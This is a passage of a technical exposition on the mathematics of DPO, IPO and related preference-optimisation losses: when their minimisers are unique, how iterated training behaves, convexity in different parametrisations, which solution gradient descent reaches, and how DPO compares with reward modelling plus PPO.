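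For DPO, Chen and colleagues state a weaker result about weighted averages of the gaps. A small change that makes μ more uniform, or that samples the lowest-scoring response more often, should strictly reduce these averages. But they cannot strictly decrease for Bradley–Terry judges, because DPO's minimiser then doesn't depend on μ.

### When the policy supplies its own data

Developers often repeat preference training, using responses from the latest policy and sometimes making that policy the new reference. Each round can have a unique minimiser even if the policies don't converge over successive rounds.

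Chen and colleagues model this for IPO with two numbers, α and λ, each between 0 and 1. In each round, the reference policy is proportional to π_t^α π_ref^(1−α), where π_t is the current policy. The sampling distribution is λπ_t + (1 − λ)π₀, where π₀ is a fixed source of responses. If α = 0, the reference never changes, and if λ = 1, all new responses come from the current policy. The next policy is the exact IPO minimiser for that reference policy and sampling distribution.

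They prove that if

α + (λ/(2τ)) ‖P − ½‖ < 1,

there is a unique fixed point, meaning a policy that the update leaves unchanged, and the sequence converges to it from any starting policy that gives every response positive probability. Here ‖P − ½‖ is the largest singular value of the matrix of win rates minus one half. The proof shows that each update brings any two policies closer together, when it measures distance in logits.

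Uniqueness holds more widely than this condition suggests. For any α below 1, suppose π and π′ are both fixed points. Subtract their update equations, multiply by π(y) − π′(y) and add over responses. The preference term vanishes because one response's margin over another is the negative of the other's margin over it. What remains is

(1 − α) Σ [log π(y) − log π′(y)][π(y) − π′(y)] = 0.

Each term is positive unless π(y) = π′(y), so the two policies are the same. A fixed point also exists, because the updates keep the log-ratios bounded whenever α < 1. The theorem's condition is therefore needed only to guarantee that training reaches the fixed point.

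The rock-paper-scissors example shows the difference. Three responses beat each other in a cycle, each with probability ½ + a, and π_ref and π₀ are uniform. The uniform policy is a fixed point, but Chen and colleagues prove that it is unstable if

α² + a²λ²/(3τ²) > 1.

If the current policy slightly favours one response, the next round favours the response that beats it, and the round after that favours the response that beats that one. When the inequality holds, these swings grow. With a = 0.25, a fixed reference and sampling entirely from the current policy, they grow at any τ below 0.144, and the convergence theorem guarantees stability above 0.217. With α = 0.5 the two thresholds rise to 0.167 and 0.433, and with α = 1 the uniform policy is unstable at every τ if λ is positive.

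When preferences are strongly transitive, the problem is instead that repeated rounds of IPO can make the policy nearly deterministic. At a fixed point with α < 1, the log-ratio relative to the original π_ref is q(y)/(τ(1 − α)) plus a constant, so repeatedly refreshing the reference has the same effect as reducing τ to τ(1 − α). Suppose there are two responses, the better one wins 75% of the time, π_ref is uniform and τ = 0.1. One round of IPO gives the better response a probability of 92%. Repeated rounds with α = 0.5 raise it to 99.3%, and with α = 0.9 the worse response has a probability of about 10^(−11). At α = 1, Chen and colleagues prove that the policy converges to always giving the best response, under a slightly stricter form of strong transitivity.

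They also iterated the update for 3,000 rounds on their HelpSteer examples, which have four responses each. For each pair of responses, they picked one of the dataset's quality attributes at random and converted the difference between the two responses' scores on it into a win rate. This gave 118 cyclic sets of preferences and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. Larger values of α and λ/τ produced stronger oscillations on the cyclic sets and more concentrated policies on the transitive ones. The random choice of attributes helps create cycles, so these counts don't show how common cycles are among real judges.

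### Zero loss with the worse response ahead

The ranking results above assume a uniform π_ref. With any other reference policy, they apply to the log-ratios, and the order of the probabilities can be different. Zero IPO loss on a pair can therefore leave the worse response more likely, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* proves, because reaching zero loss only multiplies the reference policy's winner-to-loser ratio by e^(1/(2τ)). If that ratio is 0.1 and τ = 0.5, the trained ratio is 0.1 × e, or 0.27, so the worse response is still almost four times as likely as the better one. Training longer or adding more identical verdicts won't change this. With this reference ratio, the winner becomes more likely only if τ is below 0.217.

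DPO's minimiser can have the wrong order too, if judges disagree about the pair. If 60% of them prefer y_w and τ = 0.5, DPO multiplies the reference ratio by 1.5², or 2.25, so a ratio of 0.1 rises only to 0.225. For the same votes, IPO raises it to 0.12. Both results are expected, because a regularised objective is designed to give weight to the reference policy. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the preferred response is the more probable one, and anyone who needs that has to check it separately.

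In practice, this limit accounts for only part of the ranking errors. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* compares four open models from 2023 and 2024 with the rankings that perfect optimisation would have produced on the AlpacaFarm validation data. The models gave the preferred response the higher probability on 40% to 42% of pairs. Perfect optimisation would have given medians of 93% to 99% over a range of regularisation strengths. Response length explains some of the shortfall, since longer responses have lower probabilities and judges often prefer them. After adjusting for length, the models reached 53% or 54%, while the medians for perfect optimisation were between 73% and 98%.

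The researchers also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on a public dialogue dataset. When the validation loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly, although the training loss had fallen steadily. To correct a pair, training must bring the DPO loss on it down to −log σ(τc), where c is the log of the ratio of the loser's probability to the winner's under the reference policy. At τ = 0.1, this threshold is 0.58 if the loser is ten times as likely as the winner, but 0.0067 if c is 50, which is possible for long responses. Training could therefore reduce the average loss by widening the margins on pairs the model already ranked correctly, and it stopped far from the minimiser.

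## Local and global minima once a model has parameters

The uniqueness results so far apply to tabular policies, but language models are trained by adjusting weights that all responses share. Zeng and colleagues point out that the formula for π_r comes from optimising over all policies, and that a given network may be unable to represent π_r. Even if it can, training may stop at a local minimum that is not global.

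Whether DPO and IPO are convex, and whether they can have false local minima, depends on the quantities that training adjusts:

| What training adjusts | Always convex? | Can false local minima exist? |
|---|---|---|
| One logit per response | Yes | No |
| Positive probabilities of the responses | No | No |
| One free logit per token in each context | No | No |
| Weights on fixed features | Yes | No |
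| Weights of a non-linear model | No | Yes, in some models |

### Convexity depends on the coordinates

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo et al., 2024) writes DPO, IPO and a related method, SLiC, as different functions of the same log-ratio difference d. All three functions are convex, so the losses are convex in the response logits, as shown earlier for DPO and IPO. SLiC's loss, max(0, 1 − βd), is not strictly convex. It is zero whenever d is at least 1/β, so it has many minimisers even when the only possible responses are the two in a single pair.

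In terms of probabilities, DPO and IPO can lose their convexity. Take two responses, a uniform reference policy and τ = 1/8, and let y₁ always win. IPO's target for d is then 4. With p for π(y₁), the loss is (log(p/(1 − p)) − 4)² and its second derivative is

2[1 + (log(p/(1 − p)) − 4)(2p − 1)] / (p(1 − p))².

At p = 0.8 the second derivative is −44, so the loss is not convex. The loss there is 6.83, above the average of its values at 0.7 and 0.9, which is 6.59. It still has only one minimum, because the log-odds increase with p, so the loss falls until p reaches σ(4), about 0.982, and rises after that.

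DPO's loss on the same pair is log(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^τ). At τ = 1 this is −log p, which is convex. At τ = 0.1 it is concave for p above about 0.53, but it still decreases all the way to p = 1.

Changing coordinates can destroy convexity because convexity is defined along straight lines, and the change bends them. For example, the midpoint between the policies p = 0.5 and p = 0.98 is p = 0.74 if we average probabilities, but p = 0.875 if we average log-odds. The minima stay the same, as in the uniqueness proof for IPO, because the map between probabilities and log-odds is continuous in both directions.

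*The effect of smooth parametrizations on nonconvex optimization landscapes* (Levin, Kileel and Boumal, 2022) extends this argument to maps that are not one-to-one. Parameters are a global minimum exactly when the policy they produce is a global minimum among the policies the model can represent. If the map from parameters to policies is open, every local minimum in the parameters also gives a local minimum among those policies, for any continuous loss. Open means that small changes to the parameters can produce every representable policy close enough to the current one. If the map is not open, some smooth loss has a local minimum in the parameters that does not give one among the policies.

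The map from token logits to policies can be open even when the loss isn't convex in the logits. A token's log-probability is its logit minus the log of a sum of exponentials. In d, these log-sums cancel wherever the winner and the loser share a context, but not after their first different token. Suppose the loser's last token is one of two equally likely options under π_ref, and IPO's target is 5. At the reference policy, the loss has a second derivative of −2 in that token's logit, so it isn't convex. If every context has its own free logits, however, they can produce any nearby policy, and there are no false local minima. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) proposes other training losses and proves that they are convex in the logits at each token. DPO and IPO don't have this property for responses of several tokens.

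### When log-ratios are linear in features

The simplest model with shared parameters describes each response by a list of m numbers, its features φ(x, y), and sets

π_θ(y|x) proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(θ·φ(x, y)).

The weights θ are the same for every prompt, and θ = 0 gives the reference policy. For a compared pair, let z = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′). The normalising constant cancels, so d = θ·z. Because d is linear in θ, the DPO and IPO losses are both convex in θ.

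To find out when the minimising θ is unique, let M be the average of the matrices zzᵀ over all records. This is the second-moment matrix of the feature differences. For any direction v,

vᵀMv = average of (z·v)².

The second derivative of the average IPO loss along v is twice the average of (z·v)² over the records. For DPO, it is the average of (z·v)² with each record weighted by the positive factor τ²σ(τd)σ(−τd). Both second derivatives are zero exactly when z·v = 0 for every compared pair. If M has full rank, only v = 0 satisfies this condition, so IPO has exactly one minimising θ and DPO has at most one. If M has lower rank, some nonzero v satisfies it, and adding any multiple of that v to a minimiser gives another minimiser.

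DPO's minimiser must also exist. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) shows that DPO with a log-linear policy reduces to logistic regression. A minimiser therefore exists unless moving the parameters in some direction v raises the winner's score relative to the loser's on at least one record and lowers it on none. When prompts share features, DPO can have a minimiser even if tabular DPO has none. Suppose each of 100 prompts has one comparison, the two responses always differ by 100 words, and the longer one wins 80 times. Tabular DPO has no minimiser because every prompt's verdict is unanimous. If length in hundreds of words is the only feature, DPO has a unique minimiser at θ = log(4)/τ.

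The minimising policy can be unique even when the parameters are not. If two features are identical, raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount changes no probability. In one simulation, Han and colleagues use features that include a description of the prompt, which is the same for every response and so cancels from every feature difference. These parameter directions make M singular but do not affect the policy. Han and colleagues therefore require M to have full rank only on the space spanned by the feature differences of all admissible pairs. If the feature differences of the compared pairs span that space and a minimiser exists, the minimising policy is unique. For a tabular policy, each response has its own feature, and M is the graph Laplacian divided by the number of records. The rank condition is then the same as the earlier condition that each prompt's comparison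 graph must be connected.

Even with full rank, the estimate of θ can be unreliable, because the loss may be nearly flat in some direction. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) bounds the squared parameter error of a DPO variant designed to handle shifts in the data distribution. With n comparisons and a smallest eigenvalue of at least λ, the bound is proportional to 1/(λ√n). *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) shows that, with high probability, the matrix from a finite sample differs from the population matrix by at most a multiple of √(m log m / n). The sample matrix has full rank once this difference falls below the population matrix's smallest eigenvalue. Its rank cannot exceed n, so θ is undetermined whenever there are fewer comparisons than independent features.

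A poorly determined direction matters only to the extent that it changes the policy. Han and colleagues prove that, with enough data, DPO's shortfall in J is at most a constant times

(1/n) trace(I Σ⁺).

Here Σ is the second-moment matrix of the gradients of τd, equal to τ²M in the linear case, and Σ⁺ is its pseudoinverse. The Fisher information matrix I measures how much a small change in the parameters changes the policy. They also prove a matching lower bound on the average shortfall of any method. In their tabular simulation, choosing pairs to minimise this trace gave the smallest shortfall. Choosing responses in proportion to π_ref did poorly and barely improved with more verdicts.

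### What features imply about unseen responses

Features can remove the freedom that a tabular policy has over responses that no judge saw. In the earlier example with τ = 1, the three responses are equally likely, y₁ always beats y₂, and nobody has compared y₃ with anything. If length is the only feature and y₁ has 200 words, y₂ has 100 and y₃ has 400, then IPO's target of 0.5 for d fixes the weight at 0.5 per hundred words. The unique minimiser is (0.23, 0.14, 0.63).

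The data contain no evidence that judges would like y₃. As calculated earlier, the intended probability of y₃ lies between 0.23 and 0.44, so the model's 0.63 is too high even if y₃ would win every comparison. If y₃ had 150 words instead, the model would give it a probability of 0.33, which is right if y₃ would win half its comparisons.

The same verdict gives a different minimiser if the model uses a different feature. If the only feature is politeness, with a score of 1 for y₁ and 0 for the other two, the minimiser is (0.45, 0.27, 0.27). If y₃ is 400 words long and the model uses both features, minimising the loss determines only the sum of the two weights. The minimisers are all the policies that give every response a positive probability and make y₁ 1.65 times as likely as y₂, so y₃ can again have any probability between 0 and 1.

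Language models generalise from features such as length, although nobody chooses these features explicitly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise online posts. They then used linear regression to predict the log-ratios of responses to new prompts from response length alone. Length explained much more of the variation in the smallest model than in the larger ones, and more when the settings kept the policy closer to π_ref.

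Kim and colleagues observed that one gradient step on a single pair made the winner more likely and the loser less likely. It also made a response similar in meaning to the winner noticeably more likely, while the probabilities of unrelated responses hardly changed. When they took a step on many pairs at once, many of the winners became less likely, which they attribute to such interactions between responses.

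### Rank deficiency in direct alignment losses

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues explain the multiple minimisers of DPO, IPO and SLiC using a matrix Q, with a row for each record and a column for each combination of prompt and response. Each row contains 1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 elsewhere, so multiplying Q by the list of log-ratios gives every record's d. Q has far more columns than rows, so the log-ratios can change in many directions without changing any d. These directions form the null space of Q.

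This explanation is consistent with the count of connected components, because QᵀQ is the Laplacian of the comparison graphs. The null space always includes one constant shift per prompt, which doesn't change the policy, so a null space alone does not prove that several policies minimise the loss. There is more than one minimising policy only if the null space has more dimensions than there are prompts, a condition that language data easily meet.

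Their Proposition 1 states that infinitely many minimisers give probability to unseen responses if some direction in the null space involves only responses from the data and every prompt has a response outside the data. They describe the first condition as the harder one and use conflicting verdicts to satisfy it. But any dataset satisfies it, since one can raise the log-ratios of all the responses in one connected component by the same amount. DPO needs conflicting verdicts for a minimiser to exist.

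In their example, which matches the printed version of D3, y₁ and y₂ beat each other once and y₃ never appears. They list (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) as minimisers of the DPO loss, which implies a uniform reference policy. The second policy gives y₁ and y₂ zero probability, which causes the 0/0 problem described earlier. Replacing it with (0.001, 0.001, 0.998) avoids this and supports the same conclusion.

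The researchers also tested training on a small artificial task in which the policy chooses one of three actions at each of three steps, giving 27 possible sequences. They trained a recurrent neural network on three demonstrations and then on a single comparison between two of them, using DPO, IPO or SLiC with β set to 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5. All three methods tended to move a large share of the probability to sequences outside the comparison, and much of it went to only a few of those sequences. Repeated DPO runs at β = 0.1 were noisy, which the researchers attribute to the DPO problem having many solutions.

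A tabular policy with 27 responses and one comparison has 25 free dimensions under IPO. The explanation is less certain for DPO, which has no minimiser after a single win. The DPO runs could also have differed because they had reached different values of d. Comparing them at the same loss would separate the two explanations, because DPO's loss on a single record determines d.

### Three small non-linear models

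The first model has two responses and two parameters, a and b, and sets d = ab. If IPO's target is c > 0, the loss is (ab − c)². Its gradient is zero at the origin and wherever ab = c. The origin is a saddle, because the loss falls along the line a = b and rises along the line a = −b. The points where ab = c form a curve with two branches, and all of them are global minima. With c = 4, for example, (1, 4), (2, 2) and (−2, −2) all have zero loss and produce the same policy. The minimising policy is therefore unique even though many parameter values produce it, and every local minimum is global.

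LoRA, a common way to fine-tune language models with few trainable parameters, has a similar structure because it adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. Training usually starts with one of them at zero and the other random, which reproduces the reference policy without starting at the saddle. With three factors, d = abe, the matrix of second derivatives at the origin is zero, so we can't use it to detect the directions in which the loss falls. Levin and colleagues show that this is a general obstacle for linear networks with three or more layers.

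The second model has one parameter and sets d = t³ − 3t. At τ = 0.1 IPO's target is 5, so the loss is (t³ − 3t − 5)². Its derivative is

6(t³ − 3t − 5)(t² − 1),

which is zero at t = −1, t = 1 and t = 2.28. The loss at these points is 9, 49 and 0. The point t = −1 is a false local minimum, where d is 2, because no nearby value of t raises d any further. In Levin and colleagues' terms, the map from t to d is not open there.

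With a uniform reference policy, y₁ has a probability of 0.88 at the false minimum, t = −1, and 0.993 at the global one. The value t = 2 also gives d = 2, and so the same policy as t = −1, but the loss has a nonzero slope there and gradient descent continues to the global minimum. Three values of t give the reference policy. With small steps, gradient descent reaches the global minimum from t = 1.73 but converges to the false minimum from t = 0 or t = −1.73. DPO has the same false minimum if y₁ always wins, even though it then has no global minimiser.

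A third model shows that parameters can also make the best policy non-unique. Suppose y₁ and y₂ are evenly matched, y₁ always beats y₃, and both pairs have the same number of comparisons. At τ = 0.1, the unique tabular IPO minimiser has u(y₁) − u(y₂) = 0 and u(y₁) − u(y₃) = 5. Now let the model have a single parameter t, and let these two differences be t and t². Apart from a constant and a common factor, the loss is

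t² + (t² − 5)²,

which has two global minima at t = ±2.12. With a uniform reference policy, one gives (0.88, 0.11, 0.01) and the other gives (0.11, 0.89, 0.001). The comparison graph is connected, but the model cannot represent the tabular minimiser, and two very different policies are equally good substitutes. Training that starts near the reference policy, at t = 0, could end at either.

### What is proved for neural networks

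The map from a neural network's weights to the function it computes is generally not open. Levin and colleagues cite a proof of this for all non-constant Lipschitz activation functions, including the usual ones. By their theorem, some smooth loss then has a false local minimum in the weights. This does not show that DPO or IPO has one on any particular dataset.

There is a sufficient condition for a stationary point of IPO to be a global minimum. Suppose each prompt has one comparison, and write dᵢ for the log-ratio difference on record i. The gradient of the summed loss is

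2 Σ (dᵢ − 1/(2τ)) ∇dᵢ.

If the gradients ∇dᵢ are linearly independent, this sum is zero only if every dᵢ equals its target, and the loss is then zero. Independence is plausible for a large network, which has many more weights than comparisons, but one has to check it at the point where training stops. In the second toy model it fails at t = −1, where the gradient of d is zero. When the gradients are independent, DPO has no stationary point, because the coefficients −τσ(−τdᵢ) are never zero. But independence does not make the policy unique, because with more weights than comparisons, many weight settings fit the data, and they may give unseen responses different probabilities.

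Convergence results for more general networks guarantee less. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) derives explicit constants for log-linear policies and notes that its convergence argument extends to neural networks if the log-policy and its gradient are Lipschitz continuous. This smoothness can ensure that the gradient becomes small, but the gradient is also small near a saddle point or a local minimum that is not global. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies a related objective in which two policies compete. It finds that this objective is not convex in the parameters and that global convergence cannot be guaranteed without further assumptions.

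These results also bear on a lemma in *Imbuing Large Language Models with Bidirectional Logic for Robust Chain Repair*, which states that DPO has a unique stationary point in the parameters, assuming only that π_ref gives every response positive probability. Exchanging hidden units leaves a network's outputs unchanged, so a stationary point would normally have copies at other parameter values. The paper also claims that stochastic gradient descent brings the loss within O(1/√T) of its minimum after T steps. This requires convexity in the weights or a similar condition, because smoothness alone does not rule out local minima that are not global.

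### How to test a trained model

On a small problem, one can compare the trained network with the exact tabular minimiser. The 27-sequence task would be suitable if its comparisons formed a connected graph and, for DPO, its wins formed a strongly connected one. Solving the Laplacian equations gives the IPO minimiser directly, and any convex optimiser can find the DPO minimiser. If the network's loss stays above the tabular minimum, training may have stopped too early or at a local minimum that is not global, or the network may be unable to represent the best policy. Restarting from different weights and trying a larger network help distinguish these causes. If the loss reaches the tabular minimum, the network's policy must match the tabular one.

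For a full-sized model, one can train several times with different random seeds and compare the probabilities that the trained models assign to the same responses, including both responses in the data and responses sampled from each model. Comparing the weights would be misleading, because different weights can produce the same policy. Agreement between seeds is only weak evidence of uniqueness, because fine-tuning runs usually start from the same pretrained weights and may all reach the same minimiser even if there are many. Varying the starting weights or the optimiser makes the test stronger.

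Runs are best compared at equal loss. The average IPO loss exceeds the tabular minimum by exactly the mean squared error in d, measured against the tabular minimiser on the training records. If two runs are each within ε of that minimum, their values of d differ by at most 2√ε in root mean square. With one comparison per prompt, the tabular minimum is zero, so two runs with a loss of 0.25 can differ in d by at most 1 by the same measure. If such runs agree closely on the compared pairs but give very different probabilities to other responses, the comparisons have not determined those probabilities.

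When d is large, policies with nearly equal DPO losses can differ greatly. *LSC-DPO* (2026) measures how strongly DPO is still learning by the factor σ(−τd), which scales each record's gradient. In the summarisation experiment described earlier, the average d was 73, which gives a factor of only 0.0007 at τ = 0.1. Raising d from 73 to 100 lowers the loss by less than 0.001 but multiplies the winner-to-loser odds by more than 10^11.

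The quality of the outputs has to be measured separately. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained their three sizes of Pythia with seven values of β and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with those in the dataset. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the share of pairs with the correct sign of d was a good guide to the win rate. Losses at different β are hard to compare, but shares of correct signs can be compared directly. For IPO, this share was weakly related to the win rate, but only because larger models did better on both, and the relationship disappeared within each model size.

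## Which policy training reaches when several fit equally well

When many policies minimise the loss, the policy that training reaches depends on where training starts and how each step changes the model. For a tabular policy, we can work out which minimiser gradient descent reaches. If DPO has no minimiser, the result also depends on when training stops. In a language model, responses share weights, so training can lower the probability of responses that judges preferred.

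### Gradient descent with one logit per response

A record with winner y_w and loser y_l has loss ℓ(d), where d equals s(y_w) − s(y_l) plus a constant. The derivative of this loss is ℓ′(d) with respect to the winner's logit, −ℓ′(d) with respect to the loser's, and zero with respect to all the others. A gradient step therefore raises one logit by as much as it lowers the other. Both responses belong to the same connected component of the comparison graph, so the sum of the logits in each component never changes. Random batches and momentum don't affect this, because they only add and rescale such steps.

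Let v(y) be the change in the logit of response y since training started at π_ref, so that π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(v(y)). If a minimiser exists, minimising the loss fixes the differences in v between responses in the same component. Gradient descent also keeps the sum of v over each component at its starting value of zero. These two conditions determine every v(y), so gradient descent with small enough steps can converge to only one of the many minimisers.

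In the example with three equally likely responses, y₃ unseen and τ = 1, IPO's target for d is 0.5. Gradient descent therefore reaches v = (0.25, −0.25, 0), which gives the policy (0.42, 0.25, 0.33). This is the intended policy π* if y₃ would win half its comparisons. That condition assumes μ produces y₁ and y₂ equally often. If μ produced y₁ 80% of the time, training would reach the same policy, but that policy would be π* only if y₃ won 35% of its comparisons.

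Kim and colleagues write that DPO leaves the policy unchanged at a response that never appears in the data. With free logits, the response's logit stays the same, but its probability can change slightly. Here it falls from 0.333 to 0.326 because the other two weights exp(v) now add up to more than 2. In general, if π_ref is uniform within each component, an unseen response cannot gain probability, because the changes v in each component average zero and exp is convex, so exp(v) averages at least 1.

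Gradient descent on an underdetermined least-squares problem, started from zero, reaches the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, as Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) recall in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. For a tabular policy, this is the minimiser with the smallest Σ v(y)², which is usually not the one closest to π_ref in KL divergence. At τ = 0.1 in the same example, gradient descent reaches (0.92, 0.006, 0.08), whose KL divergence from π_ref is 0.79. The minimiser with the smallest KL divergence is (0.51, 0.003, 0.49), at 0.39. Starting at π_ref thus keeps the policy near it as measured by Σ v(y)², but not as measured by the KL divergence in the original objective J.

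Optimisers other than gradient descent can reach different minimisers. Suppose y₁ is preferred once to y₂ and once to y₃, and y₄ is unseen. At the start, the gradient for y₁ is twice as large as for y₂ or y₃, so gradient descent moves their logits in the ratio 2 : −1 : −1. Adam's first step rescales each gradient, so it raises the logit of y₁ and lowers those of y₂ and y₃ by about the same amount. The sum of the three logits then falls, which leaves y₄ with a larger share than under gradient descent.

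### When DPO has no minimiser to reach

If y₁ beats y₂ in the only record, DPO keeps pushing the two logits apart. Let t be the learning rate times the number of steps. With small steps, d grows at the rate 2τσ(−τd), and solving this equation gives

τd + e^(τd) − 1 = 2τ²t.

After long training, d is therefore about log(2τ²t)/τ. For the three equally likely responses at τ = 1, training passes through these policies:

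| t | DPO loss | π(y₁) | π(y₂) | π(y₃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.374 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.054 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.93 | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.98 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |

No row solves the optimisation problem, so the policy depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. With DPO at τ = 0.1, every tenfold increase in t eventually adds about 23 to d, which multiplies the odds of the winner against the loser by about 10^10. With IPO, the distance to the target shrinks as e^(−4t), so by t = 2 it is 0.03% of its initial value and further training changes almost nothing.

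Soudry and colleagues analyse this kind of growth for logistic regression on separable data, meaning data that some setting of the weights classifies without error. For DPO with a tabular policy, the data are separable when the wins contain no cycles. They prove that the weights after t steps of gradient descent are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The vector ŵ is the maximum-margin solution, the shortest vector that gives every record a margin of at least 1. In DPO, the margin is τd. For the ranking in which y_a beats y_b, y_b beats y_c and y_a beats y_c, this makes ŵ equal to (1, 0, −1)/τ. The three logits spread out evenly, as in the sequence of policies that we used earlier to show that this dataset has no minimiser.

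The limiting direction doesn't depend on the starting point, whereas IPO's result does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes this kind of difference to the shape of the loss, since underdetermined regression has a whole set of finite solutions and separable classification has none. But the direction alone doesn't determine a policy. Suppose there are five equally likely responses, y₁ beats y₂ twice, y₃ beats y₄ once, and y₅ is unseen. The maximum-margin direction raises the logits of y₁ and y₃ at the same rate, but this doesn't make them equally likely. The second win for y₁ affects only the part of the logits that stays bounded, and it makes y₁ more likely than y₃ by a factor that approaches 2^(1/(2τ)), or 32 at τ = 0.1. The policy then approaches (0.97, 0, 0.03, 0, 0), with no probability on y₅, although Fisch and colleagues showed that policies concentrated on an unseen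 response can also bring the DPO loss to zero.

The direction also converges slowly. While the loss falls as 1/t, the distance to the limiting direction shrinks only as 1/log t. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves that more aggressive step sizes improve this rate to log(t)/√t for linear models with an exponential loss. So a learning-rate schedule can change the policy that a given number of steps produces. With Adam, even the limiting direction can differ. Soudry and colleagues ran it for two million epochs on a small dataset, and it did not converge to the maximum-margin solution. This matters for DPO because AdamW, a variant of Adam, is the default optimiser for aligning language models, according to Zeng and colleagues.

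Developers often use the loss on held-out data to decide when to stop training. Soudry and colleagues prove that this loss eventually grows like log t if the maximum-margin solution misclassifies even one held-out example. In their experiment with an image classifier, the held-out loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between epochs 50 and 4,000, while the error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They recommend monitoring the error rate instead, which is good advice for a classifier because its decisions do not depend on the size of its weights. A language model samples its responses, so larger logits change what it writes even if every pair keeps the same order. Using ranking accuracy to decide when to stop DPO could therefore leave a policy that is far more extreme than the judgements justify.

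### Does reward modelling exclude any of DPO's solutions?

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with the two-stage procedure of RLHF, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, for the second stage. Its Theorem 4.1 states that the policies obtained by fitting a reward model and then optimising J with PPO are a proper subset of the policies that minimise the DPO loss. DPO can therefore return every policy that the two-stage procedure can, and some others.

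To prove the inclusion, let r be a reward function that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss. If PPO finds the exact optimum of J, it returns π_r. Substituting π_r into the DPO loss gives the Bradley–Terry loss of r, because the normalising constant cancels. No policy can have a lower DPO loss, since τ times that policy's log-ratios would then be a reward function with a lower Bradley–Terry loss than r. So π_r minimises the DPO loss.

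To prove that the subset is proper, they use three responses and one record, in which y₁ is preferred to y₂. The reference policy π_ref is (0.5, 0.5, 0). If a and b are the trained probabilities of y₁ and y₂, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^τ), which is zero when b = 0 and a is positive. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) therefore minimises it. PPO cannot return this policy, because π_ref gives y₃ zero probability and the KL divergence would be infinite. Zeng and colleagues repeat the example with (α, 0, 1 − α) for any α in [0, 1), but the loss is undefined at α = 0, where y₁ and y₂ both have probability zero.

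The example contains zeros in two places, but only one is essential. The zero for y₂ appears because no finite reward best fits a single win, so the reward model has no minimiser either. Letting y₁ win four comparisons out of five avoids this, and the theorem's conclusion still holds. At τ = 1, DPO then has (0.08, 0.02, 0.9) among its minimisers, while the two-stage procedure gives (0.8, 0.2, 0).

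The difference between the two methods disappears if π_ref gives y₃ a small positive probability. Let π_ref be (0.495, 0.495, 0.01), with the same five votes. A reward function that puts y₁ above y₂ by log 4 and y₃ above y₁ by 6.3 fits the votes as well as any other, because no judge compared y₃. Its optimal policy is again (0.08, 0.02, 0.9). More generally, Azar and colleagues show that every DPO minimiser comes from a best-fitting reward. The DPO minimisers are therefore exactly the optimal policies for best-fitting rewards when the reward function is unrestricted and all policies have the support of π_ref. A language model with a softmax output gives every sequence positive probability, so the theorem doesn't establish a difference between the two methods for such models.

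For tabular models, even the training paths coincide. If the rewards start at zero and DPO starts at π_ref, gradient descent changes DPO's τv in the same way as the rewards, but at τ² times the speed. The DPO policy at time t is therefore π_r for the reward model at time τ²t.

Differences in practice must therefore come from other features of the two procedures. A reward network and a policy network may generalise differently to unseen responses. PPO also generates responses during training and applies the KL penalty to them, so it can correct drift from π_ref that doesn't affect DPO's loss. And if π_ref almost never produces a response, PPO is unlikely to sample and reinforce it, even if the reward model overrates it. Xu and colleagues identify the narrow coverage of the data as the root cause, and note that it affects reward models too.

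### Evidence from a small network and from language models

Xu and colleagues tested their argument on eight prompts and eight responses, with one best response per prompt. The policy and the reward model were small neural networks, and the data covered only some of the prompt-response pairs. DPO raised the probabilities of several responses absent from the data, one from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some such responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low and learned the best responses.

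This result is not an instance of the counterexample, because 0.11 is not zero. Free logits would not produce this result either if the reference probabilities were all close to 1/8, because unseen responses then cannot gain much. The network's shared weights are a more likely cause.

Their language-model experiment used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They labelled the more helpful response as preferred when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. The starting model was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, the model the dataset's creators released.

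| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| With pairs of two unsafe responses removed | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| With pairs of two safe responses removed | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

In each round, iterative DPO generated new responses, labelled them with a learned reward model and made the latest policy the new reference. Its safety rate matched PPO's, but its responses were much less helpful.

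Xu and colleagues conclude that a mismatch between the model's outputs and the data harms DPO. The results fit this explanation, but each change to the procedure did more than reduce the mismatch. Fine-tuning on safe responses also trains the model directly to be safe, and removing pairs changes which preferences the data contain. The experiment does not show how much of the gap arises because the loss has several minimisers.

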